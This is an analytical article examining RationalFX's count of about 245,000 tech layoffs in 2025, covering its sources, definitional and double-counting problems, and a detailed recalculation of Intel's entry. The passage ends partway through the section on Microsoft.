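# RationalFX's count of 245,000 global tech layoffs in 2025

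## What RationalFX reported and how it made the count

In January 2026 the website RationalFX reported that technology companies around the world had laid off 244,851 people in 2025. It assigned 170,630 of these layoffs to companies headquartered in the United States, and it linked 69,840 to artificial intelligence and automation. The trade press repeated the numbers within days, and at least one article treated all the layoffs as caused by AI.

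No statistical office counts technology layoffs worldwide. Private trackers try to do so by publishing lists that their editors compile and regularly update from news, company statements and official notices. RationalFX calculated its total by adding up the layoffs these trackers had already recorded.

News stories about job cuts tend to mix up four terms. In a layoff, an employer dismisses a worker because it is cutting jobs, not because of anything the worker did. Resignations, retirements and the sale of a business unit are not layoffs. An announced cut is the number of jobs an employer says it will eliminate, which it may do later, in part or never. A headcount reduction is the fall in a company's number of employees between two dates, from all causes. Attrition is the loss of workers who resign or retire and whom the employer does not replace.

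The differences can run to thousands of people at a single company. Verizon's new chief executive said in October 2025 that the company would soon lay off 13,000 employees. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) cites figures from the trade publication Light Reading showing that Verizon's headcount then fell by 10,300 in the last three months of the year. The chipmaker STMicroelectronics spoke of 5,000 departures over three years, but its chief executive expected about 2,000 of them to come from attrition. Counting all 5,000 as layoffs would therefore overstate the company's layoffs by about 2,000.

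A layoff count also does not measure how much an industry has shrunk, because companies hire too. IEEE ComSoc's page cites an estimate by the trade group CompTIA that US technology employment rose from 8.7 million in 2020 to 9.6 million in 2023 and was still 9.6 million in 2025. Companies made hundreds of thousands of layoffs between 2023 and 2025.

### Who RationalFX is

The name RationalFX first belonged to a British payments company, Rational Foreign Exchange Limited, which converted currencies and sent payments for businesses and private clients. ClearBank (2021), one of its suppliers, described it as a leading payments and foreign exchange provider that began in 2005. The company failed two years before the layoff count that now carries its name. Its directors concluded that it was insolvent, and on 29 November 2023 it entered special administration, an insolvency procedure for payment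 firms, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited enters special administration* (2023). Customers had already lost access to their money, as City A.M.'s *Funds not protected as Canary Wharf firm RationalFX goes under* (2023) reported. The company was still in administration in July 2025, when a High Court judge, Mellor (2025), approved a plan for returning what remained of the customers' funds in *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited (in Special Administration), Re*. By then another firm, iBanFirst, had bought the customer list.

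The web domain rationalfx.com connects the payments company to the layoff reports. The administrators' notice, Interpath's *Special administrators appointed to Rational Foreign Exchange Limited* (2023), directed customers to email addresses at that domain. The layoff reports appeared there in 2025, in a part of the site labelled "forex-brokers". Journalists have since described the publisher in several ways. Network World, a trade magazine, called it a UK-based financial services company. ITWeb (2026) called it a "forex trading firm", and ChannelNews' *AI Sparks Massive Layoffs In the Profitable Tech Sector* (2026) called it a "personal finance and trading education platform".

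The last description probably fits best. Most likely, the website stayed up after the payments business ended, and somebody now publishes articles there under the old name. But RationalFX did not identify an owner in its January releases, and no public record settles the matter. A writer quoting the figures is safer calling the source "the website RationalFX" than "the UK financial services firm".

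Alan Cohen, whom RationalFX calls an analyst, wrote the 2025 editions and supplied the comments that newspapers quoted. Daniel Lane signed the second of the two January releases as "Data Analyst". RationalFX is not a labour statistics body, and its published method uses neither employer surveys nor payroll data.

### The headline figures

ITEdgeNews (2026), an African technology news site, printed the first January release at length. RationalFX assigned 170,630 layoffs at 220 companies to the United States, or 69.7% of the world total. India followed with 19,049, Japan with 11,608 and Ireland with 11,500. The United Kingdom came tenth, with 1,866. RationalFX sorted these numbers by the location of each company's head office, so they do not show where the dismissed people worked. It linked 69,840 layoffs, 28.5% of the total, to AI and automation. RationalFX called its total of 244,851 a minimum,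 saying that companies rarely comment on reports of layoffs.

Intel has the largest entry, with 33,900 layoffs, followed by Amazon with 19,555 and Microsoft with 19,215, although the same release later gives Microsoft's figure as 20,009. RationalFX gave the combined total for the three companies as "over 72,700". The sum is 72,670 with the lower Microsoft figure and 73,464 with the higher one. The error is too small to matter to the overall count, but it suggests that nobody checked the text against the spreadsheet before sending it out.

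Verizon is next with 15,000, followed by the Indian IT services company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) with 12,000, the consultancy Accenture with 11,000 and, in the count as it stood in October, Panasonic with 10,000. These seven entries account for 49% of the world total. The last four are round thousands, as expected of numbers taken from corporate announcements rather than a tally of people who left. About half of a total that looks exact therefore comes from a few approximate numbers, and an error in the Intel entry alone could be larger than the combined layoffs RationalFX recorded for Spain, Switzerland, Sweden and Israel.

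### The published method

In the January releases, RationalFX described its method only by listing its sources, and referred readers to a full report on its website and a public spreadsheet on Google Drive for the rest. Attempts to open them failed. The fullest account of the method therefore comes from two earlier editions of the same study, which are both titled *The Tech Industry's Workforce Crisis* and share much of their wording. Cohen (2025), a February article, covers the layoffs of 2024, and Electronics Media (2025) covers 2025 up to late July.

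The team started from TrueUp, a tech job portal that also lists layoffs. For the 2024 count, Cohen said, they went through "well over a thousand" announcements there. They then searched TechCrunch, a technology news site, and Layoffs.fyi, another layoff tracker. They also searched several databases of WARN notices, which US law requires many employers to give before a large layoff or plant closing. They added up the figures for each company, so that several rounds at Microsoft became one number, and classified each company by the country of its headquarters. Finally, they ranked companies by jobs cut and countries by the total jobs cut by companies based there.

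RationalFX earlier described WARN notices as a supplement to TrueUp. In January it moved them to the top of its list of sources and called the sources "verified", which could easily lead readers to think the count relied mainly on official filings.

RationalFX also contradicted itself in the methodology note. It wrote first that it classified companies by headquarters, and then that it ranked countries by the layoffs of companies "operating within them". Only the first can be right, because the American total includes people whom US companies laid off at offices and factories abroad, according to Electronics Media's text.

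The most serious gap is that RationalFX published no rule for deciding which layoffs were AI-related, though it counted 69,840 of them. It did not state whether the employer had to name AI as the reason or whether a journalist's inference was enough. Nor did it explain whether it counted the whole cut or only part of it when a company blamed AI for some of the layoffs. An outsider therefore cannot reproduce the number or tell what kind of evidence supports it.

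RationalFX did not define a technology company. Its 2024 list included the carmakers Tesla and Li Auto and the Turkish delivery app Getir, and in 2025 it added layoffs at Northvolt, a bankrupt Swedish battery maker. A stricter definition would give a smaller total. RationalFX also did not explain how it chose between sources that disagreed about the same cut, or how it treated cuts planned over several years.

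Cohen conceded in February 2025 that the best sources on job cuts are American and cater mostly to English-speaking readers. He added that Western media seldom cover mass layoffs in China because the information is hard to confirm, and that the United States might be "overrepresented". The January 2026 releases omit this caveat, although the American share had risen to almost 70%.

### Two releases with the same total

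RationalFX had published its first release by 9 January 2026. The second followed in late January, and Africa Eye Report's *2025's AI-related Tech Job Cuts Neared 70,000* (2026) reproduced it under Lane's name. Both releases give 244,851 layoffs, including 69,840 linked to AI, but they describe these numbers differently.

In the first, RationalFX said the layoffs were announced between 1 January and 31 December 2025. In the second, it wrote "between January 2025 and January 2026". The total is the same in both, but it should have risen if the second count included January 2026, because RationalFX counted 30,700 further layoffs in about the first six weeks of that year. The later wording is therefore almost certainly careless, and the figure covers calendar year 2025.

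The descriptions of the AI figure are harder to reconcile. In its first release, RationalFX described the 69,840 cuts as "directly linked to the adoption of AI and automation technologies". In the second, it attributed the same cuts to "company restructuring and the expanding use of AI", then later on the page called them "directly linked to AI and automation" again. Restructuring is a much wider category than automation, since it includes closing a division to save money even if no software takes over the work. If the number includes cuts of that kind, "linked to AI" is too strong a description. The second release also lists the ten largest AI entries, with Amazon (14,000), TCS and Accenture at the top. RationalFX described all three as cases of AI and reorganisation together, so the broader description is safer to assume.

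RationalFX contradicted itself about what caused the whole year's layoffs. In the first release, Cohen set 2025 apart from "earlier layoff waves driven by over-hiring". In the second, RationalFX reported that companies had "unwound pandemic-era over-hiring" during 2025.

Cohen also called the rapid adoption of automation and AI "the dominant force" behind the year's cuts. His own count supports that poorly, because it shows no link to AI for 175,011 layoffs, more than 71% of the total. Nobody has published the criteria for deciding which layoffs are linked to AI. AI could still be the largest single cause if the other layoffs had many smaller causes, but RationalFX published no breakdown of them.

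### The projections during 2025 and the total for 2024

RationalFX issued running totals through the year and twice projected them forward. The arithmetic is simple: divide the layoffs so far by the days elapsed, then multiply by 365. In an article that the magazine Business Today printed in June, Cohen (2025), in *The Tech Industry's Workforce Crisis*, counted 90,471 layoffs by 20 May, the 140th day of the year. That is 646 a day, and it gives 235,871 for the full year. The late-July edition had 138,978 layoffs by 27 July, or 665 a day, and a projection of 242,713. (RationalFX divided by 209 days there, though 27 July is day 208. The correct figures are 668 a day and 243,880.)

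The October figure in the table below comes from IEEE ComSoc, which credits it to the Silicon Valley Business Journal. It is very probably RationalFX's too, because it draws on the same four sources and IEEE ComSoc quotes Cohen's comments on the layoffs on the same page.

| Counted up to | Layoffs since 1 January 2025 | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | 90,471 | 646 |
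| 27 July | 138,978 | 713 |
| 21 October | about 184,000 | about 520 |
| 31 December | 244,851 | about 860 |

The July projection differed from the final total by less than 1%. Both figures rest on RationalFX's own tally, so their agreement doesn't confirm the count. If RationalFX overcounted in spring and kept overcounting in the same way until December, the two figures would still match.

The July projection came close partly by luck, because it assumed a steady pace and the layoffs came unevenly. A higher Intel entry, further rounds at Microsoft and the announcement from TCS account for about 70% of the increase between May and July. The late summer was slow. Then Amazon announced 14,000 cuts in late October, and Verizon's 15,000, which were not on the October list of the largest cuts, entered the count. Without those two entries, the year would have ended near 216,000 and the July projection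 would have looked much too high. RationalFX's projection in February 2026 had the same weakness. It suggested, based on 30,700 layoffs, that 2026 was on course to pass 2025, but more than half of those layoffs were at Amazon.

The 2025 total is 13% lower than the 280,991 layoffs Cohen had reported for 2024. RationalFX wrote in its second January release that layoffs "surged in 2025", but elsewhere in the same text it acknowledged the "relative slowdown" from roughly 281,000 that its data show. In May, when Cohen was projecting about 236,000 layoffs for 2025, he thought the year might bring the fewest job cuts since 2021. The final figure was only 4% above that projection.

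The fall in RationalFX's total came entirely from outside the United States. Its American total rose by 8%, from 157,950 to 170,630, while the number of American companies in the count dropped from 267 to 220, so the average entry for a US company grew from about 590 layoffs to about 775. The total for the rest of the world dropped by 40%, from 123,041 to 74,221. Some of that drop may be real, since the 2024 list had very large entries for Samsung, Li Auto and SAP. But the same pattern would appear if the compilers had found fewer foreign announcements. Germany had nearly 20,000 layoffs in the 2024 count but was outside the top ten in 2025, which means it had no more than the United Kingdom's 1,866. Until someone explains that drop, the year-on-year comparison is weak evidence about actual layoffs, though it does show that "surged" is the wrong word for RationalFX's own numbers.

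### How the press repeated the figures

The earliest dated story appears to be Mzekandaba's *2025 global tech sector layoffs surpass 200k* (2026), which the South African site ITWeb published on 9 January. Mzekandaba followed the release closely, including its statement that 170,630 people at 220 companies were "fired", and added that Amazon had attributed its October cuts to AI in a memo to staff. The story gives no other count for comparison. The Guardian Nigeria's *244,851 tech workers lose jobs in one year* (2026) then took its figures from ITWeb. Digital Journal reproduced whole passages of the release almost word for word, and ITEdgeNews posted its copy on 19 January. A search for 244,851 therefore turns up many outlets, all of which got the figure directly or indirectly from the same spreadsheet.

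Some retellings made the claims stronger. Slashdot's *Global Tech-Sector Layoffs Surpass 244,000 In 2025* (2026), a 13 January repost that brought Network World's article to a wider audience, said Intel had reduced its headcount from 109,000 to around 75,000 by the end of 2025. Six months earlier, RationalFX had described the 75,000 as Intel's plan. TV360 Nigeria's *Global Tech Industry Sees Massive Layoffs Amid AI Investments in 2025* made the strongest claim. Its opening sentence described the rise of artificial intelligence as "triggering 244,851 layoffs", three and a half times the number RationalFX had linked to AI.

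## Finding the layoff announcements

Only one of RationalFX's four sources, the WARN notices, comes straight from employers. The other three, TrueUp, Layoffs.fyi and TechCrunch's running list, cover only the layoffs that their compilers found and chose to include.

### WARN notices

The U.S. *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, in force since 1989, covers businesses with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers and recent hires. It also covers businesses where 100 employees of any kind together work 4,000 hours a week. These employers must give 60 days' written notice of a plant closing or mass layoff to the workers or their union, the state, and the head of the local government.

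A closing counts if at least 50 people lose their jobs at a single site within 30 days. A layoff without a closing counts if it affects at least 500 people at the site, or at least 50 if they make up at least 33% of the staff there. An employer that dismisses people at one site in small batches over 90 days must add the batches together, unless it can show they had separate causes. Resignations, retirements and dismissals for misconduct do not count.

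Many layoffs fall below these thresholds. If a company dismisses 300 of the 1,000 people at one office, federal law requires no notice, because the cut is fewer than 500 people and only 30% of the site. Employers also do not have to add up losses at different sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 primer, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, so a company could dismiss 40 people at each of 20 offices, 800 in all, and file nothing. The law also does not cover contract workers whom another firm employs and pays.

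Fifteen states had their own versions of the law by the end of 2025, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *The Rapid Expansion of Mini-WARN Acts* (2025). California's applies to sites that have had 75 or more employees in the past year, according to California EDD, the state's employment department. It requires notice for any layoff of 50 or more people within 30 days, regardless of their share of the staff, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023). It also requires notice of a closing, regardless of how many people are affected, according to Akin Gump's *WARN Update*. New York's law covers businesses with at least 50 full-time employees and requires 90 days' notice, according to the law firm Proskauer. Older guidance from the New York State Department of Labor, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification*, sets the threshold for a mass layoff at 25 workers if they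 make up at least a third of the site's staff, and at 250 otherwise. The 300 dismissals in the example would therefore require notice in both states. Washington State, home to Microsoft and Amazon, passed a law in 2025 that covers employers with at least 50 employees, according to Mondaq's *Washington State Joins the Mini-WARN Act Club*.

These stricter laws make layoffs easier to find where American technology companies cluster. By late July 2025, RationalFX had attributed more than 80% of its American layoffs to companies based in California and Washington, according to Electronics Media.

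In a notice, the employer must describe the planned action, state whether it is permanent, give the expected dates and name a contact person. Federal law does not generally require a reason for the layoff, so most notices do not help determine whether AI played a part, though New York has recently added a disclosure about AI. A notice also does not identify the wider round of cuts it belongs to, which makes double counting harder to avoid.

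A notice is official because an employer sent it to a government office, but it describes a plan. The US Department of Labor has no power to investigate whether employers comply, so workers have to sue. An employer owes each worker at most 60 days of back pay and benefits, minus wages and voluntary payments already made, so a company can dismiss people immediately and pay them for the missing notice period.

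The Congressional Research Service cites only one large check of the notices. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, compared 5,349 notices with federal records of mass layoffs and closings and could match only 717, or 13%. The layoffs in the unmatched notices may still have happened, since the two sets of records may describe the same event differently. The auditors also found 1,257 events that seemed to require a notice but had none on file.

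No federal office collects WARN notices, so anyone compiling a national list has to check each state separately. LayoffTracker (2026), a site that uses only WARN notices, reports that some states publish structured data while others post PDFs. Some update daily and others quarterly, so a layoff can appear months late. Arkansas, Wyoming and New Hampshire don't publish their notices, although New Hampshire has its own WARN law. States issue corrections as amended notices, and a compiler who doesn't match an amended notice to the original will count the same layoff twice.

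### The three lists

Layoffs.fyi has the clearest rules. Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco, began it in March 2020 to help laid-off workers find new jobs, and he enters the layoffs himself. He accepts a layoff if the media have reported it, the company has announced it or he can verify it another way. Each entry links to its source. He leaves out rumours and says his totals are probably too low as a result. The home page, Layoffs.fyi's *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, asks readers to report anything missing.

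Some companies announce only a percentage, or confirm a layoff but refuse to give its size. Layoffs.fyi still lists these rounds. Keenable's *Layoffs.fyi now counts 115,430 tech workers cut across 152 companies* (2026), an automatically compiled page, shows a dash for each one and leaves it out of the totals.

TechCrunch's list is closer to ordinary journalism. Its reporters keep one long article for each year and add a short entry when they learn of a layoff. An entry can describe a cut of unknown size, which anyone compiling a total must then skip or estimate. Which companies appear seems to depend on what the editors think belongs on a technology site.

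TrueUp matters most because RationalFX started there, but TrueUp's methods are also the hardest to establish. CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) describes TrueUp's count as people "either laid off or part of announced cuts", so the total combines completed layoffs with planned ones. It is unclear who at TrueUp enters a layoff, what evidence they need, which companies qualify, or what they do when a company gives no number.

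RationalFX probably followed whatever TrueUp decided on these points. TrueUp's total for 2025, about 246,000, is within half a percent of RationalFX's. Such a close match would be unlikely if RationalFX had built its count independently from four sources. More likely, it used TrueUp's list with few changes and added little from the other three.

The lists also share sources. Lee accepts media reports, which include TechCrunch's. If a layoff appears on three lists, all three compilers may have read the same article, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

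### What counts as a technology company

Lee told *Slate* in 2023 that he had no strict definition of a tech company. He includes companies that sell software and usually those that have raised venture capital, but he said, "I might change my mind." His coverage has also widened. Axios' *Sign of the times* (July 2022) described the site as tracking startups and technology companies that had recently gone public, which would exclude Intel and Microsoft.

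The companies RationalFX named in 2025 suggest that it defines "tech company" loosely. They include the rocket maker Blue Origin, the property broker Redfin and the online furniture shop Wayfair, with 1,070 layoffs. IT Edge News' *Google's suspected layoffs could push tech sector job cuts to 250k* (2025), a copy of a RationalFX release from that spring, also lists the scooter maker Ola Electric and the electric van company Arrival.

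Each of the larger borderline companies has some claim to being a tech company. Verizon runs data networks, but it is a phone company with shops and call centres. Panasonic makes electronics, but also household appliances and batteries. Northvolt made car batteries, which most people would call manufacturing, but it raised money and attracted press coverage like a technology startup. IT services firms such as TCS and Accenture have a stronger claim because they sell programmers' work, and a count that left them out would look odd to most readers in India.

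Carmakers show why any rule about which companies to include has flaws. RationalFX counted Cruise, the self-driving car subsidiary of General Motors. A compiler who includes Cruise but not General Motors will count a laid-off programmer at Cruise but miss one in General Motors' own IT department, where the company cut hundreds of jobs in May 2026. Including a whole carmaker, as RationalFX did with Tesla in 2024, adds assembly workers to the count. A count of layoffs at technology companies is therefore not a count of laid-off technology workers, although headlines often treat the two as the same.

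The table removes the disputed companies from RationalFX's total step by step. It uses the spring release's figure of 3,053 for Northvolt and RationalFX's round numbers for the others.

| Companies included | Layoffs in 2025 | Difference from RationalFX's total |
|---|---|---|
| RationalFX's full list | 244,851 | none |
| Without Northvolt | 241,798 | −1.2% |
| Also without Panasonic | 231,798 | −5.3% |
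| Also without Verizon | 216,798 | −11.5% |
| Also without TCS and Accenture | 193,798 | −20.9% |

Northvolt, Panasonic and Verizon can reasonably be left out, which lowers the total by 28,053. The country ranking changes more. Japan drops from 11,608 layoffs to 1,608 without Panasonic, and Sweden from 3,718 to 665 without Northvolt, which puts both below the United Kingdom's 1,866. The American share rises slightly, from 69.7% to 71.8%, because the removals take proportionally more from the rest of the world.

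### Reports that nobody confirms

Newspapers often learn of a layoff from employees or leaked memos, and the company then declines to comment. Anyone compiling a count can include such a report and risk counting dismissals that never happen, or wait for confirmation that the company may not give. Lee's rules allow layoffs that the media have reported, even if the company has not announced them, but exclude rumours.

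It is less clear whether RationalFX counted unconfirmed reports. It said that companies rarely comment and warned that the true figures "may be much higher", according to IT Edge News' *2025's tech layoffs total 245,000* (2026). The warning makes sense if RationalFX left unconfirmed reports out. If it included them, the total could be too high as well as too low, since some of the reported cuts may have been smaller than the press said or may not have happened. RationalFX listed "independent layoff reports" among its evidence without explaining how it decided which reports to accept.

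### Counting one layoff twice

Imagine that a company announces in March that it will cut 10,000 jobs worldwide. TrueUp lists 10,000. In April the company files a notice for 1,200 workers in California and another for 800 in Washington, and in May it amends the Washington notice to 900. All these people are among the 10,000. A compiler who adds every record gets:

10,000 + 1,200 + 800 + 900 = 12,900

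Of the 2,900 excess layoffs, 2,100 are real layoffs counted twice, and the other 800 come from a notice that the company had replaced.

Ignoring every notice that could belong to an announcement already on the list prevents double counting, but it can miss later cuts. Suppose the company dismisses 300 more people in California in September without telling the press. The notice looks just like the earlier ones, so a compiler who assumes it belongs to the March announcement will miss 300 layoffs. Telling them apart requires comparing sites and dates and tracking how many of the original 10,000 layoffs have not yet appeared in notices, which is slow across several hundred companies.

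A company that announces a layoff in late November and gives 60 days' notice will dismiss people in January. RationalFX counted announcements made in 2025, while LayoffTracker uses the date of the layoff itself when it has one. Anyone who combines the two kinds of record may count the same people in both years.

RationalFX wrote that it "aggregated" the figures for each company, which could mean that it carefully matched overlapping announcements or simply added them up. Its Swiss totals suggest that it avoided the worst double counting. STMicroelectronics announced about 3,000 cuts in January 2025 and raised the plan to 5,000 in June. RationalFX's Swiss total was 3,050 in the spring, all of it from STMicroelectronics, and 5,156 at the end of the year. If RationalFX had added the second announcement to the first, the year-end total would have been more than 8,000.

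The totals also suggest that RationalFX did not add thousands of state notices to TrueUp's list. Doing so should have put its total well above TrueUp's 246,000, but it is slightly below. TrueUp's own list may still count some layoffs twice, and RationalFX would have copied any such errors.

### Missing countries, and why the errors pull apart

RationalFX acknowledged early on that it probably overrepresented American layoffs because data from markets such as China are hard to collect. ITPro's *Tech layoffs have already topped 26,000 in 2025* (2025) reported this alongside a count of 26,215 cuts, of which 18,168 (69.3%) were at US companies. The same caveat applies to the full-year count, in which the American share was almost identical.

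China is not among the top ten countries in the January ranking, so RationalFX must have found no more than 1,866 layoffs in 2025 at all Chinese technology companies combined. That is very hard to believe for a country with one of the world's largest technology industries, so the count may miss many layoffs there. Press coverage is thin, and China has no WARN notices to make up for it.

American layoffs are "overrepresented" because missing Chinese layoffs make the world total too low, which makes the American share of it too high. The omission does not inflate the American figure of 170,630.

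The total also leaves out layoffs below the WARN thresholds, rounds with no reported number, and cuts that no company confirms, which makes it too low. A broad definition of the sector, duplicates, and announced cuts that companies later abandon make it too high. These errors have separate causes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Readers who prefer a narrower definition of the sector can subtract Verizon's layoffs, but nobody can count layoffs that left no record.

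RationalFX nevertheless called 244,851 "a minimum". Any layoffs it missed would make the true total higher, but the figure is a minimum only if technology companies really did lay off everyone in the count and no one was counted twice. Even if every entry is accurate, the count falls to 216,798 for a reader who does not regard Verizon, Panasonic and Northvolt as technology companies.

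## Turning announcements into numbers of people

RationalFX kept one number for each company. At the largest companies, that number was often not a count of people who had lost their jobs. Intel's entry of 33,900, or 14% of the global total, is more than twice what the company's filings support.

### Four quantities in one column

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees says it will cut 100 jobs. It dismisses 60 people, does not replace 25 who resign or retire, and deletes 15 posts that were already vacant. In the same year it sells a workshop with 40 staff and hires 30 people for a new product. A journalist could truthfully report any of these numbers:

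| Quantity | Number | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| People dismissed | 60 | |
| Jobs the company planned to cut | 100 | 60 + 25 + 15 |
| Jobs left unfilled | 40 | 25 + 15 |
| Fall in headcount | 95 | 60 + 25 + 40 − 30 |

Only the 60 dismissals are layoffs. The fall in headcount is close to the announced cut only because the sale and the hiring together nearly offset the 15 vacant posts. If the company had hired 100 people, its headcount would have fallen by 25, less than half the number of people dismissed.

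RationalFX described its total as employees who "have been laid off", so the column should count people who were dismissed. If a company reports that number, a compiler should use it. If the company has only announced a plan, the compiler should start with the announced cut and subtract expected attrition, vacant posts and the staff of any business being sold. The fall in headcount is a useful check, but it can replace the other figures only when the company also reports its hires, resignations and business sales for the same period.

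For plans that run for several years, the simplest rule is to count each job in the year the worker leaves. If the company publishes no schedule, the compiler can divide the job cuts evenly over the plan's years and label the result an estimate. If the company expects to finish within a few months, the compiler can count all the cuts in the year of the announcement.

The alternative is to count every plan in full when the company announces it. That avoids guessing about dates and is a reasonable way to measure what employers intend. But the total then counts announced cuts, so "laid off in 2025" is the wrong label.

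### How Intel's entry reached 33,900

In the June edition, Cohen listed 21,780 layoffs at Intel, exactly 20% of the company's headcount of 108,900 at the end of 2024. The percentage came from the press. Bloomberg had reported in April that Intel would cut 20% of its staff, according to CRN's *Intel’s Workforce To Shrink By Nearly A Quarter By Year’s End*. When chief executive Lip-Bu Tan announced the plan days later, the company declined to give a number. Cohen acknowledged that executives would not confirm the figure of 20,000 then in circulation, but still counted 21,780. RationalFX therefore counted at least one unconfirmed report, which made up 24% of its world total in June.

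Intel published a year-end target on 24 July. Five days later Lane (2025), in *Research finds global tech sector layoffs close to 140,000*, raised the entry to 33,900 and quoted Cohen's explanation of the arithmetic:

108,900 employees in December 2024 − 75,000 planned for December 2025 = 33,900

Cohen wrote that he had reached his higher figure "despite media reports saying Intel is cutting 25,000 jobs". *Intel plans to slash 25,000 jobs in 2025* (Lutz, 2025), published in Fortune, had given that number. The switch from a percentage to a subtraction added 12,120 layoffs, a quarter of the increase in RationalFX's world total between May and July.

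In July, Lane gave 33,900 as an estimate of the jobs Intel was "expected" to cut by the end of December. In January, RationalFX presented the same number as a count of actual cuts, writing that Intel "cut 33,900 jobs last year".

Other publications did the same subtraction. Entrepreneur's *Intel Is Laying Off 33,000 Employees in Turnaround Plan* (2025) also said that Intel had already laid off about 21,000 people between April and June. That cannot be right, because Intel (2025) reported 102,600 employees at the end of March and 101,400 at the end of June. The 21,000 is probably the April press estimate, reported as a completed layoff.

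### What the 75,000 covered

Intel splits its employees into groups. The largest is what it calls the core workforce. It reports separately the staff of Mobileye, a subsidiary that makes driver-assistance technology, together with those of some smaller subsidiaries. At the end of 2024 it also still counted 4,000 people in a business making NAND memory chips, which it was selling to the South Korean company SK hynix. Intel published these figures with its results:

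| Employees | 28 Dec 2024 | 28 June 2025 | 27 Sept 2025 | 27 Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core workforce | 99,500 | 96,400 | 83,300 | 80,100 |
| Mobileye and other subsidiaries | 5,400 | 5,000 | 5,100 | 5,000 |
| NAND memory business | 4,000 | none | none | none |
| Total | 108,900 | 101,400 | 88,400 | 85,100 |

In the results attached to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator, Intel said it planned to end the year with "a core workforce of about 75,000 employees", so the target belongs to the top row. RationalFX subtracted that target from the total in the bottom row, and so counted all 9,400 people at Mobileye, the other subsidiaries and the memory business as laid off.

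The mistake was easy to make because Tan, in a memo to staff on the same day, *Steps in the Right Direction* (2025), wrote of "a global workforce of about 75,000 employees" and left out the word "core". CRN later changed its story to explain how Intel classifies its staff, and compared the target with the 99,500 core employees.

That comparison gives a planned fall of 24,500, which Manufacturing Dive (2025) reported as a plan to lay off about 24,500 workers. Fortune's 25,000 looks like the same number rounded up. Both figures are too high for layoffs, because Intel expected to reach 75,000 through "workforce reductions and attrition". Rogoway (2025), in The Oregonian article *Intel says a fifth of its workforce will be gone*, separated the causes more carefully. Job cuts would remove 15% of the workforce, and attrition and the pending sale of Altera, Intel's programmable chip business, would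 reduce it further.

These figures are roughly consistent. Intel's core workforce going from 96,400 in June to 75,000 in December meant a loss of 21,400 employees. Job cuts of 15% would account for about 14,500 of them and Altera for about 3,000, which leaves about 3,900 for attrition. Under Intel's plan, layoffs therefore made up fewer than half of the 33,900 that RationalFX counted.

### What happened at Intel by December

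Intel ended the year with 80,100 core employees, 5,100 more than its target, and 85,100 employees in total. CRN's *Intel Confirms Data Center Group Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Results* (2026) noted that the total had fallen by 23,800, or 22%.

About 7,000 of the 23,800 people left Intel's headcount because Intel sold the businesses they worked in. The sale of its memory business closed on 27 March and removed 4,000. On 12 September Intel sold 51% of Altera and stopped counting its staff of about 3,000. Intel did not lay off either group, so neither belongs in its entry in the layoff count.

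Correcting RationalFX's figure one step at a time gives:

| Step | Change | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| RationalFX's entry | | 33,900 |
| Remove staff outside the core workforce, whom the target did not cover | −9,400 | 24,500 |
| Use the actual core workforce instead of the target | −5,100 | 19,400 |
| Remove Altera's staff | −3,000 | 16,400 |

Before RationalFX published in January, there was already reason to doubt that Intel would end 2025 with 75,000 employees. Intel still had 88,400 in late September, so reaching 75,000 would have taken another 13,400 departures in three months. Tom's Hardware reported the September figure but made a related mistake, saying that Intel had let go of as many as 20,500 employees in about three months. Headcount fell by 20,500 over the nine months after December 2024, and that total includes the 7,000 people in the memory business and Altera.

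### How many of the 16,400 were layoffs

The remaining 16,400 is still a net figure:

fall in headcount = layoffs + resignations + retirements − hires

Intel has published only some of these terms. In Intel's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, the company gave an "undesired turnover rate" of 7.9%, up from 5.9% in 2024. This is the share of regular employees who left voluntarily. It leaves out retirements, voluntary separation packages, eliminated jobs and staff who went with a sold business. The core workforce averaged about 91,000 during the year, so roughly 7,000 people resigned. (Intel does not explain what it divides by, so the estimate is rough.)

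The company also said that it "limited hiring", but didn't say how many people it hired. If it hired nobody, it laid off at most about 9,400 people, and fewer after subtracting retirements. Each person it hired would raise that maximum by one.

Intel's stated plan points to a higher figure. A 15% cut would be 14,640 people based on the core workforce at the end of March, or 14,925 based on the workforce at the end of 2024. Rogoway wrote of more than 15,000 jobs. If Intel laid off 15,000 people and another 7,000 resigned, it must have hired at least 5,600 for its workforce to fall by only 16,400. That is possible for a company of its size, but it is a lot for a year of limited hiring.

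Some of the planned layoffs also slipped into 2026. Intel said it had completed "a substantial majority" of the plan's actions by the fourth quarter. At the end of December it had not yet paid $417 million of the $1.45 billion it had set aside for severance under the plan. For all these reasons, 15,000 is more likely to be too high than too low, but it is the best-supported round number.

The severance money provides a separate check on the number of people. Divided among 15,000 people, $1.45 billion comes to about $97,000 each, compared with about $43,000 each for RationalFX's 33,900. The year before, Intel set aside $2.3 billion to eliminate about 15,000 jobs, or about $154,000 each. That plan included buyouts and early retirement, which may have made it more expensive, but if RationalFX's figure were right, the cost per person would have fallen by almost three quarters in one year.

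American layoff notices show that the cuts were large, but they are too incomplete to settle the matter. Manufacturing Dive put the US layoffs in the month before 24 July at more than 5,000, and OPB (2025), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported another 669 in that state in November.

With 15,000 for Intel, RationalFX's world total falls from 244,851 to 225,951.

The Intel entry also makes it harder to explain why RationalFX's total nearly matches TrueUp's. Cohen presented the subtraction as RationalFX's own work, which would be unlikely if RationalFX had copied almost all of its count from TrueUp. Either TrueUp listed a similar number for Intel, or the differences between the two lists happen to cancel out.

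### Microsoft

The January release gives two figures for Microsoft, 19,215 and 20,009. The lower figure was already on the October list that IEEE ComSoc published. The higher one may come from a later update that changed only part of the text.

Three rounds make up most of Microsoft's entry. In January 2025 the company dismissed about 1% of its staff, around 2,000 people, for poor performance. It announced about 6,000 job cuts in May, according to Electronics Media, and 9,000 more in July, around 4% of its workforce, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The rounds add up to about 17,000 people. Each was a separate programme, and none was scheduled over several years.

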